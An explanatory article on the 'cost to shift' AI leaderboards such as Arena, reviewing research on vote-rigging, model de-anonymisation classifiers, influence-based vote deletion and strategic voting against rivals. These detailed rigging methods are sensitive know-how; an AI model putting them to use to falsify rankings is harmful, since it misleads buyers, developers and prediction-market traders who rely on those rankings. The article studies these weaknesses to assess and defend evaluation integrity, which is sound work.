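# Cost to shift: how cheaply AI leaderboards can be manipulated, and whether the price should be published

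## What does it mean to put a cost on shifting a leaderboard?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, usually language models, by some measure of performance. Buyers use leaderboards to choose models, and developers cite them when announcing new ones, which gives some people a reason to cheat. A small body of research now tries to measure how hard cheating would be. Its central quantity is the cost to shift, which is the minimum resources a specified actor needs to produce a specified change in a ranking by a specified method. Those resources may be votes, extra model entries, training runs or money. Papers define the quantity differently, often under other names, and a figure from one paper rarely transfers to another. The figure must be clear before it makes sense to ask whether leaderboards should publish it beside each score.

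Leaderboards score models in three main ways. One is the arena, which ranks models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks one. The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard using 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520.

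The organisers of a benchmark aggregate run every model through a fixed set of tasks, mark the results, and combine the marks using a rule such as the mean, without any voters. A recent example is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology, and ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first.

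In a judge-model ranking, a language model grades the answers. Arena's researchers also built one of these, Arena-Hard, which Arena's *How It Works* lists among the team's 2025 publications. Its judge model compares each contestant's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Judge-model rankings overlap with arenas, since a judge model's choices between pairs of answers can be analyzed with the same statistical methods as human votes.

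### From one vote to a score

Suppose a visitor asks Arena to reword a letter of complaint. Two unnamed models answer side by side, the visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then shows which models wrote the two. Each such comparison is called a battle. Three rules in Arena's *FAQ* matter most to a manipulator: only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, the site draws a new pair of models after each vote, and visitors may submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a particular model unless they can recognise it from its answers, a skill that researchers call de-anonymisation.

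The vote then joins all the earlier ones, and Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. This is a statistical model from 1952 that gives each contestant a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and only the difference between the two strengths matters. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, set out the fitting step. A computer searches for the strengths under which the recorded wins and losses are most probable, with one model's strength fixed at zero to anchor the scale.

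Because the fit uses all battles at once, a model's score depends on how its rivals do against everyone else. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vote on two other models can therefore move the target model, the one whose rank the manipulator wants to change. The timing of a vote matters less than it once did. Arena began with Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts two scores after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it announced its move to the Bradley–Terry model, and in the basic version of that model a vote counts the same whenever it was cast. Arena has since added a reweighting step, which it describes as a way to treat models with few battles fairly.

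Published scores still look like chess ratings. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a step that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call purely cosmetic. Chess ratings also work in powers of ten where the formula above has powers of e, and *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces early Arena code with the same constants. If A and B now stand for the published scores, the formula becomes

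P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The order at the top of the table rests on quite small differences in what voters prefer. On 22 November the top two text models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, were 7 points apart. Leaving ties aside, Carbon should win about 51 of every 100 battles between them, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) = 0.510. The tenth model, 26 points behind the leader, should still win about 46 in 100 against it. A gap of 100 points would mean 64 wins in 100, and a gap of 400 would mean 91. Where Arena also corrects for style features such as length and formatting, these odds apply to answers of similar style.

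### What the price has to specify

A cost to shift has five parts: an actor, a set of permitted actions, a target change, a unit and a data snapshot. A figure that leaves out any one of these is hard to interpret.

A cost estimate should specify the actor first, because that limits most of the other details. An ordinary visitor to an arena can write prompts and vote. A developer can also enter models, including several versions of the same one, and can train them with the leaderboard in mind. Only the site's operator, or someone who has broken into its systems, can delete or alter recorded votes. The estimate should also state which actions are permitted, since a developer who is willing to test ten versions of a model may not be willing to hire voters.

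The target change may be a gain of one place, first place, or entry into the top ten. The unit may be votes, model entries, datasets or dollars, and converting between them takes extra assumptions. For instance, the dollar cost of vote rigging depends on how many prompts a manipulator must submit before the right model comes up, and what each prompt costs. The snapshot is the exact set of results used in the calculation.

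Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to change a leaderboard's top model depended on whether votes were added, deleted or reversed. They worked with Arena-55k, a public set of 57,477 human votes on 64 models. Their method estimates how much each possible change to the data would shift the gap between two models, makes the most influential changes first, and then refits the ranking. Deleting five votes put a new model in first place, as did reversing three or adding nine. Not everyone could make all of these changes. An outsider might manage the nine additions, but the deletions and reversals are better read as a measure of how fragile the data are than as an attack anyone is likely to mount. All three counts are upper limits on the true minimum, because the search takes the change that looks best at each step without trying every combination and may miss smaller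 sets of votes.

The number of votes needed to shift a leaderboard also depends on the dataset. On Vision Arena, a set of 29,849 votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to delete 50 votes to change the leader, and adding votes equal to as much as 5% of the dataset did not change it. The number also depends on how many places a model is meant to gain. In simulations on about 100,000 Arena votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that a fairly large share of models could gain two or three places with strategic votes equal to less than 2% of the total. Gains of fifteen places or more took more votes, and fewer models could achieve them.

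A rough calculation on a recent table shows the same sensitivity. In a snapshot from slightly before 22 November, Arena gave the leader 1,526 points from 4,273 votes and the runner-up 1,522 points from 20,779. Against opponents of about equal strength, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that one extra win raises a model's score by roughly 347 points divided by the number of battles it has already fought, and one extra loss lowers it by the same amount. The runner-up would therefore need about 240 extra wins to close the gap. About 50 extra losses for the leader would also close it, because the leader had only a fifth as many votes. A manipulator who could only vote for the runner-up would thus need nearly five times as many votes as one who could also vote against the leader. These counts are illustrations, not prices, because they ignore ties, rounding, reweighting and any measures Arena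 takes to catch suspicious voters, and assume that the manipulator can find the right battles at no cost.

Snapshots also go out of date quickly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models on at least one of its leaderboards on each of the four days from 13 to 16 October. The gap at the top can also vary by category on the same day. On 22 November, the top model led the overall text leaderboard by 7 points but led the software and IT services category, which had 3,086,586 votes, by one point, 1,549 to 1,548.

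Outsiders can make these calculations only with the data available to them. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed the company to sharing every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce it. The company's current FAQ refers to sharing "a portion" of its voting data. The two research teams above used sets of roughly 55,000 and 100,000 votes, about 1% or less of the votes now on the text leaderboard, so their counts apply to those sets and not to the current leaderboard.

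### Why a confidence interval does not give the answer

Arena already prints a margin of error beside each score, which shows how uncertain the score is rather than how easily the ranking could be moved. In the earlier November snapshot, the leader had 1,526 ± 10 points and the runner-up 1,522 ± 5. Arena uses these confidence intervals to calculate a "rank spread" for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower limit is above its own upper limit. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its own lower limit. Both leading models had a spread of 1 to 3, so the votes were not enough to show which of the top three was best.

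A confidence interval is useful for showing how far a score might vary by chance if Arena collected the same number of votes again from the same sort of visitors with the same sort of prompts. Cost to shift covers the case where somebody selects votes to produce a particular result, which the confidence interval assumes doesn't happen.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured how well a whole ranking kept its order after up to 30 changes to the votes. Random changes barely affected the order, but the most influential changes clearly degraded it, and did so fastest when they reversed vote outcomes.

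The two quantities also respond differently to more data. By the approximation above, lifting a model 7 points takes extra wins equal to about 2% of its existing battles. Its 95% confidence interval narrows from about ± 6.8 points at 10,000 battles to about ± 0.7 at a million, but the manipulator still needs the same 2%. That 2% does grow from about 200 votes to about 20,000, which is real protection against anyone who pays by the vote. Still, we can't infer from a narrow interval alone that a rank is hard to change, or from a small dataset that it is easy. MT-Bench, with 3,355 comparisons, is about one-seventeenth the size of Arena-55k, yet Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to delete 92 comparisons to change its leader, compared with five for Arena-55k, probably because MT-Bench's top model led by more.

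Intervals can increase the number of changes needed to shift a leaderboard, if readers take them seriously. The same paper tested a stricter target, in which the challenger's lower limit must be above the incumbent's upper limit. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply swapping their places, though several datasets could still be shifted this far within a budget of 5% of the votes. A manipulator who wants an undisputed lead therefore needs many more changes than one who only wants first place, but press releases tend to report first place.

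### What a high rank is worth

The cost of shifting a leaderboard matters only in relation to the reward. According to Fleisig and colleagues, rankings affect which model people choose to use, how much publicity a company gets, funding decisions and, in the end, developers' revenue. The Next Web (2026) reported in January that developers and laboratories refer to Arena's rankings before releases and product decisions. Developers also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. If a model is then released publicly and meets Arena's policy, its score appears on the public leaderboard under its official name. A company can thus know roughly where a model will rank before announcing it.

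Investors have put a high value on the business that produces the rankings. Reuters reported on 6 January 2026 that LMArena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, triple its valuation about eight months earlier. By October the company had raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), and its annualised revenue had grown from $30 million in January to more than $100 million. Arena earns this revenue by selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. When it announced the January round, LMArena wrote of "rapid adoption by AI labs" that regard the platform as a gold standard. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its revenue suggests that the laboratories do take it seriously.

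These sums measure what Arena is worth to its investors and what customers pay for its data, not what a rank is worth to a developer. The gain from moving a model from third place to first could be far smaller or far larger than any estimate based on them. It presumably also varies a good deal between developers, since a little-known company has more to gain from a surprise appearance in the top ten than Google has from extending its lead from six points to seven.

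Traders in prediction markets, as well as developers, have money at stake in leaderboard rankings. Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges where people bet on future events, have run markets on which company will have the top AI model on a given date, with payouts based on Arena's text leaderboard. A trader who wants to profit by manipulating the ranking has no model to sell and no reputation as a developer to lose, and needs the ranking to be wrong only when the market settles.

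## How few votes decide which model ranks first?

Suppose two models, A and B, have met in 1,000 battles without a tie, and A leads by 520 wins to 480. If these battles are the only data, deleting 41 of A's wins puts B ahead by 480 to 479. Adding 41 wins for B also puts it ahead, by 521 to 520. Reversing A's wins takes only 21 changes, because each one takes a win from A and gives one to B, and it leaves B ahead by 501 to 499. Researchers call these changes drops, adds and flips.

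All of A's wins count equally here, so it doesn't matter which ones change. On an arena it matters a great deal, because A and B have also been compared with dozens of other models, and some of those votes affect the gap between A and B far more than others. Trial and error is too slow for finding the smallest set of votes that decides which model ranks first. The 57,477 votes in Arena-55k form about 1.65 billion pairs of votes. Deleting each pair in turn and refitting the ranking would take 52 years at one second per fit, and larger sets would take far longer.

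### Finding the decisive votes

The shortcut that leaderboard researchers use was first applied to economics. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, tested whether published findings depended on a handful of observations. They give every data point a weight, 1 if it counts and 0 if it does not. The fitted result changes smoothly as a weight moves from 1 towards 0, so they can use calculus to find how fast the result changes with each point's weight from a single fit. That rate is the point's influence, and statisticians call the formula for it an influence function.

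For a Bradley–Terry ranking, in the form that Oyarhoseini and colleagues use, dropping one vote changes the gap between two models' scores by approximately

−(y − p) × dᵀH⁻¹x

Here y is 1 if the first model in the battle won and 0 if it lost, and p is the probability that it wins under the fitted scores. The vector x records which two models fought, and d records which two models are being compared. The matrix H describes how precisely the votes together determine the scores. The computer has to invert H only once, so evaluating the formula for every vote is quick.

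Because of the term y − p, upsets affect the scores more than expected results do. If the fitted scores give a strong model a 95% chance of beating a weak one, y − p is 0.05 when the strong model wins and −0.95 when it loses. Deleting a loss therefore moves the scores 19 times as far as deleting a win in the same pairing.

To find a small decisive set, the analyst sorts the votes by influence and selects them in order, starting with those that most help keep the current leader ahead, until their combined influence exceeds the gap. The analyst then deletes these votes and refits the ranking from scratch to check the result, because the influence scores are straight-line approximations. In the 1,000-battle example, the formula predicts that B needs 42 drops or 39 adds, but the true number is 41 for both. After 39 adds, the count would be 520 to 519, and a refit would still put A first.

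A reversal is certain if it still appears after the refit. If the search finds none, one may still exist, because several votes can have a large joint effect even when none stands out alone, a problem known as masking. The counts below are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed to change which model ranks first.

Broderick and colleagues' best-known example is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The average effect on business profit was a loss of $4.55 per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, and removing one household turned the loss into a gain. That change is less striking because the original loss, with a standard error of 5.88, was not statistically significant. But removing 15 households produced a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which would pass a conventional significance test. Some other results they tested held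 even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

According to Broderick and colleagues, a result's fragility depends mostly on the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the size of the change that would overturn the conclusion, and the noise reflects how widely the influence of individual points varies. The noise does not shrink as the dataset grows. Results can be fragile even when the statistical model is exactly right, as some were in their simulations.

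### Two votes in 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. The set of models in the top one, three or ten changes only if a model inside it swaps places with one outside, so they tested such pairs, starting with the closest. They let the search delete any vote, including votes on other models. They handled ties as Arena did at the time, counting a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and a tie as one win for each.

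On Arena-55k, deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed which model ranked first. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker opponents. One user asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b. The other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 preview was originally first, but deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have overtaken GPT-4-1106-preview.

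The researchers showed both pairs of answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such a voter may have clicked on the wrong answer or not been paying attention. That is plausible, but it does not mean the ranking is better without those votes. A model that beats weak opponents 95% of the time should still lose to them once in 20 battles, so deleting only the upsets that hurt one model makes that model look stronger than it is.

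Careless voting spread evenly over the data would do far less damage. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted a random 1% of Arena-55k, about 575 votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted a random 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. On each of the other eight datasets they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials that deleted a random 1%.

The number of decisive votes also varied by rank. Changing which models were in the top three required deleting 29 votes, while changing the top five took three deletions and changing the top ten or top twenty took one.

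Rankings based on judge models' votes were sometimes harder to change than those based on human votes, and sometimes easier. On the Arena data, changing the leader took nine deletions out of 49,938 judge-model votes, compared with two for the human votes, but changing the top three took 24 deletions, compared with 29 for the human votes. On MT-Bench, a set of curated multi-turn questions, deleting 40 of 2,400 judge-model votes was enough to change the leader, compared with 92 of 3,355 human votes. These tests only deleted votes that had already been cast, so they don't measure how easily a contestant could fool a judge model.

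The human votes on MT-Bench, at 2.74%, were the clear exception to the pattern of fragility. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the likely reasons are its carefully written questions and its 58 expert annotators, mostly graduate students. The comparison can't settle this, because MT-Bench also covers different models and its leader was further ahead. An earlier version of the paper, which left out ties, reported that the leader won 63% of its direct battles with the runner-up on MT-Bench and 55% on Arena-55k. Separating the annotators' effect from the models' would require crowd votes and expert votes on the same answers.

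### Drops, flips and adds on seven datasets

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the deletions and also tried flips and adds. Two of their seven datasets come from sport, which helps show whether the fragility is unique to AI. The table gives the smallest number of changes each team found to replace the leader. A dash means the search found no way to do this within 5% of the dataset.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Drops, Huang, Shen and colleagues | Drops, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Adds, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
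|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arena-55k, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, judge-model votes | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | – |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 28 | 50 | 25 | – |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | – |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis, 10 players | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

In six of the seven rows, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed between half and two-thirds as many flips as drops, much as in the 520 to 480 example. In the seventh, WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by models, they needed 12 flips but 179 drops. The 179 looks like the result of a search that went wrong, especially as Huang, Shen and colleagues needed only 18 drops.

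The dashes under adds are also doubtful. A flip is a drop plus an add, so about twice as many well-chosen adds as flips should have the same effect. That is roughly 92 adds on MT-Bench, 50 on Vision Arena and 24 on WebDev Arena, all well inside the 5% limit. The search probably failed to find these solutions because it could not keep adding the same useful vote. The published algorithm picks from a fixed list of candidate battles and does not appear to allow repeats. A manipulator could repeat votes, so the dashes are not evidence that a leaderboard can withstand added votes.

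The added-vote counts in the table assume that the manipulator chooses who wins. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a weaker version, in which the higher-rated model won every added battle and the search could choose only the pairings. Changing the leader on Arena-55k still took only nine added votes. In principle, a site could therefore change which model ranks first just by choosing the pairings, without any surprising votes.

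### Why one team needed two drops and the other five

Both teams used Arena-55k, reported 57,477 votes, and described equivalent ways of handling ties. Their results are identical on three of the seven datasets, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues report the higher number on the other four. Neither paper explains the difference.

A less thorough search could explain the difference, since both counts are upper limits, but the number of flips suggests that the two teams began with slightly different gaps between the top models. Reversing a vote removes it and adds one in the opposite direction, so if deleting two votes was enough, reversing the same two should have been enough as well. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed three flips. The teams may have prepared the data differently, as their Vision Arena datasets differ in size by four votes.

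Such choices can matter more than the difference between two and five deletions. In the earlier version of their paper, which discarded ties, Huang, Shen and colleagues had to delete nine of 39,716 votes to change the leader. Anyone quoting the figure of two should therefore say how the calculation treated ties. In all of these versions, deleting less than 0.03% of the votes was enough to change the leader.

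### When the intervals have to separate

The two teams used different methods to test a possible objection: nobody should take a lead of a few points seriously, and Arena's confidence intervals already warn against it.

Huang, Shen and colleagues gave each model the best rank that its interval allows, so several models can share first place. They looked for the smallest number of votes they could delete to add a model to the group in first place or remove one. This took 29 votes on Arena-55k, 125 on Vision Arena and 160 on WebDev Arena. On Search Arena, which compares models that can search the web, it took 25 votes out of 24,469, fewer than the 61 needed to replace the leader outright. Letting models share a rank doesn't always make a leaderboard more stable, because a model may be very close to the cutoff for first place.

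Oyarhoseini and colleagues' stricter test, in which the two models' intervals must separate, required 13 times as many changes on average, but the increase varied widely. On Arena-55k, the number of drops needed rose from two to 19 and the number of flips from one to 12. Drops rose from 13 to 62 on MT-Bench and from three to 342 on WebDev Arena.

These figures are for the pair of neighbouring models in each dataset that was closest to meeting the strict condition, and none is for first place. On Arena-55k, the pair ranked 22nd and 23rd. A statistically clear win at the top could take many more votes, but the paper doesn't report how many.

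### What a small count means

The search behind these counts uses every recorded vote and the names of the models compared. An outsider can only add votes, and only on the pairs the site offers. Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran one test in which the manipulator could not choose the order of the pairs, and moving a model across a chosen rank took about 74 actions on average. The method still had the full dataset and knew every model's name in that test.

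Neither team's fit includes the reweighting step that LMArena has added to its rankings, so the two-vote count for Arena-55k applies only to an old dataset and an earlier ranking formula.

A low count does not show that the ranking method is bad, either. A sound method should place two equally good models almost level, so almost any change will reverse their order. If the score is 501 to 500, flipping one vote is enough, and a method that kept the same order would be ignoring the data. The basketball result is consistent with this, since 17 games out of 109,892 decided which team came first, and that does not mean basketball results are easy to fake.

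Closeness at the top also explains much of the Arena result. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed every battle involving the second-placed model, the number of deletions needed rose from two to 38. When they removed the second to fifth models, it rose to 63. They still consider the ranking remarkably sensitive, since 63 votes are only 0.1% of the data. But most of the 57,477 votes provide little information about any particular pair of models. With 64 models in the set, the average model was in about 1,800 battles, and 63 votes are 3.5% of that. The leading models were in more battles than average, so 63 votes would be a smaller share of theirs, but still well above 0.1%.

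The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between datasets. Oyarhoseini and colleagues report that the most influential model took part in 30.3% of the comparisons on MT-Bench and 6.2% of those on Arena-55k. As a share of that model's own battles, the decisive drops are about 9% on MT-Bench and 0.06% on Arena-55k, using the lower count of two drops for Arena-55k. MT-Bench is still much harder to shift, by a factor of about 160, compared with nearly 800 when the drops are measured as a share of the whole dataset.

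In the slides for their talk, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from the earlier statistical work that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. The rule can mislead in both directions. The lead of 520 to 480 passes because reversing it takes 41 drops in 1,000, but a lead of that size could easily arise by chance. A lead of 504,000 to 496,000 fails because 8,001 drops in a million reverse it, yet it is eight standard errors from a tie and almost certainly real. Still, the leader wins only 50.4% of the time, and a slightly different set of users or prompts might well remove that advantage. Broderick and colleagues recommend roughly this reading of fragile findings. They would keep such results but be slower to apply them to people, places or tasks that differ from the original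 sample.

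## What does it cost to rig the votes in an arena?

An outsider can only add votes to an arena, so the handful of deletions that changed the leader of Arena-55k doesn't show how hard an arena is to rig. Adding votes for a chosen model is difficult when the site hides the models' names and chooses which two answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each of these obstacles hinders a manipulator. In the attack it studies, the manipulator submits a prompt, works out whether the target model wrote either answer, and votes for it if it did or abstains if it didn't. Three members of the Chatbot Arena team are co-authors and the team supplied the simulation platform, so this is partly Arena's own account of its weaknesses.

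### Recognising a model by its answers

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. For seven well-known models, the question "Who are you?" produced the name of the model family or its maker more than 90% of the time. It was less reliable across the full set of models, never working on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-3.5 Turbo and working only 16% of the time on one version of GPT-4o. Arena also discards votes on answers that mention a model's name.

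Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to recognise models by their writing. They used 22 models and eight types of prompt, including everyday chat in several languages, maths and coding. For each type, they took 200 prompts and collected 50 answers per model to each prompt. They trained a separate classifier for every combination of prompt and target model, using simple features such as the text's length or how often each word occurs. On ordinary English prompts, word counts identified the target with 92% to 96% accuracy for the seven models above, compared with 63% to 78% for length alone. Accuracy was higher on maths, coding and non-English prompts. With the best type of prompt, it passed 95% for most models.

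These classifiers only work on prompts that the manipulator has prepared in advance. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) sets a harder task, in which one detector has to recognise a model's answers to prompts it has not seen. Given one answer from the target model and one from another model, a detector using word counts identified the target's answer 71% of the time for GPT-4o, 85% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

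Cho and Kim's own detector is a small language model trained with imitations of the target model's answers. To make these, they train a second model to imitate the target, then blend its weights with those it had before training, so that its answers only partly resemble the target's. The detector learns to score the target's real answers highest, the imitations next and other models' answers lowest. It was right 91%, 95% and 100% of the time for the same three models. It did nearly as well without seeing the prompt, so it seems to rely more on how a model writes than on how well it answers.

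A developer can recognise its own model's answers more easily, because it can calculate how likely the model was to produce a given answer. Zhao, Rush and Goyal tried this with three open models in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). Their method recognised 91% to 100% of the target model's answers and wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of the others.

### Why 696 votes take 45,000 prompts

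Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,670,250 Arena votes from 477,322 users, assuming a detector that is right 95% of the time. They counted votes separately from interactions, which are submitted prompts with or without a vote. The manipulator needed 696 votes but 45,000 interactions to move an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first.

The two numbers differ because the target is rarely in the battle. The public version of this dataset covers 129 models, and each battle uses two of them. If the site draws models evenly, any one model appears in 2 out of 129 battles, or about 1.55%. The manipulator then has to submit about 65 prompts for each chance to vote on the target, so 45,000 prompts give about 698 chances.

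The table gives some of the other results, including two from Cho and Kim's simulation, which used about 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025.

| Study | Target model | Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
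| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Cho and Kim, votes for the target only | o3 | 5th to 1st | 1,618 | 45,800 |
| Cho and Kim, also voting against the top three | o3 | 5th to 1st | 3,066 | 22,200 |

Pushing the leader down took fewer votes than lifting the runner-up, probably because the leader had only 14,514 votes in the data and the runner-up had 20,071, so each false vote moved the leader further. Models near the bottom had even fewer votes, and moving them a few places took, on average, only about 30% as many false votes as it did for the leading models.

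The published vote counts probably leave out votes cast by mistake. Nearly every count is close to 1.55% of the interactions, which is the share of battles that include the target. But the simulation assumed that the detector gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 45,000 interactions, the manipulator would mistakenly vote for some other model in about 2,200 battles, so the site would receive nearly 3,000 votes rather than the published 696. The mistaken votes should have little effect on the target's rank, but they would count towards any limit on voting.

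The assumption of equal sampling is also a simplification, and it makes rigging look harder than it is for new models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the site shows the best models more often than others. New models also appear more often while they collect votes. Zhao and colleagues ran 100 battles on Arena on 13 October 2024, two days before the public release of Yi-Lightning and Yi-Lightning-Lite, and found that each of the two models had written 10% of the answers. Because each battle has two answers, each model must have been in about 20 battles, compared with one or two under equal sampling. At that rate, 696 votes would take about 3,500 interactions.

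A new model also has few genuine votes, so each false one counts for more. Arena tells developers when testing of their model begins and which code name it will have, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which did not study false votes. Rigging a model's votes is therefore probably cheapest around its launch, when its rank also gets the most attention.

### Using the other 98% of battles

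A manipulator who votes only when the target model appears wastes about 98% of the prompts. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed how to use those prompts. Votes between other models also affect the target's rank, most obviously when the manipulator votes against the model one place above it.

The method tries to identify both models in every battle. It then calculates how each possible choice (a win for either model, a tie or no vote) would change the gap between the target and the model just above it, and picks the one that helps the target most. One version recalculates the scores from the full voting history. Another uses only the published scores and estimates the change with the Elo formula used in chess.

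Min and colleagues call every submitted battle a vote, so their votes correspond to Huang, Nasr and colleagues' interactions. In their first test, which used about 1.7 million historical votes, the manipulator knew every model's name. With 20,000 new votes, voting only for the target raised it by about four places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. Voting in every battle still raised the target by five or six places when it never appeared in one. The abstract mentions improving ranks with hundreds of votes, but in this test even voting in every battle took about 2,000 votes per place on average. The promoted models were smaller open ones ranked well below the top, such as Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B, so the result doesn't show how many votes it would take to reach first place.

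A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 votes and a classifier that had to guess the models' names. The version with access to the voting history gained about five places on average, and the version with only the published scores gained about three. Voting only for the target gained about two, even though the researchers let that strategy recognise its target every time. Publishing an arena's votes so that others can check the ranking therefore also gives some help to anyone who wants to rig it.

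Using influence scores, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed an average of about 74 actions to move a model across a chosen rank, roughly 19% fewer than the average of about 92 with Min and colleagues' method. Both averages include the basketball and tennis data. Each run stopped after 120 battles, which could lower both averages if any attempt would have taken longer.

Cho and Kim tried a simpler version in which the manipulator votes for the target when it appears, and otherwise votes against any of the three models that led at the start. For OpenAI's o3, which started fifth, this cut the interactions needed to reach first place from 45,800 to 22,200, and to reach second place from 16,800 to 2,000. The number of votes cast to reach first place nearly doubled, so the method saves prompts but leaves more votes for the site to examine. A better detector made surprisingly little difference for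 o3, which also needed 22,200 interactions to reach first place with a detector that only counted the words in each answer. Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place, needed 64,700 interactions with Cho and Kim's detector and 99,300 with the word counter.

Fleisig and colleagues compared two rules a manipulator could use to promote a target model by voting in every battle. They used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and added as many as 10,000 false votes. The greedy rule, which is close to Min and colleagues' method, refits the ranking for each possible vote and picks the vote that helps the target most. This takes a lot of computing. The quick rule needs no calculation. The manipulator votes for the target if it appears and otherwise for whichever answer seems worse, so they only have to recognise the target.

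In simulation, the greedy rule raised models by up to 20 places and brought eight into the top five. The quick rule raised them by up to 15 places but brought 15 into the top five. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move. These results assume that the manipulator can tell which answers the target model wrote. Fleisig and colleagues tested this separately, using samples in which the target had written a quarter of the answers. Their most confident guesses were right about 80% of the time or more for most open models, but only 40% to 50% of the time for closed ones.

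They explain the weakness by comparing the Bradley–Terry model to the Borda count, an election system in which a candidate scores a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Supporters of one candidate can help it by ranking its strongest rival last, whatever they really think of that rival. False votes against the target's rivals have much the same effect.

### Does a bigger arena cost more to rig?

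Fleisig and colleagues also tested whether an arena's size protects it from manipulation. They varied the dataset from 25% to 200% of its original size, resampling battles to make the larger versions, and always let the manipulator control about 10% of the battles. Under both voting rules, the number of places gained stayed about the same as the size changed. The votes needed for a given gain therefore grow roughly in proportion to the arena's size, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

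A larger arena is thus safer, but only in proportion to its size. In the 100,000-vote data, 2% of the votes was enough to lift many models two or three places. On Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, 2% would be about 185,000 votes. This is a rough extrapolation, because that leaderboard is about 46 times the largest size tested and has many more models. Still, it suggests that a new or specialised leaderboard with 100,000 votes may be much easier to rig than the main one, even if both carry the same brand.

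### Careless voters

Some visitors may vote without reading either answer. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect on rankings by randomizing a share of the votes in Arena-55k and tracking three mid-ranked models. When 10% of votes were random, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st. When 1% were random, only Mistral-7b moved, by two places.

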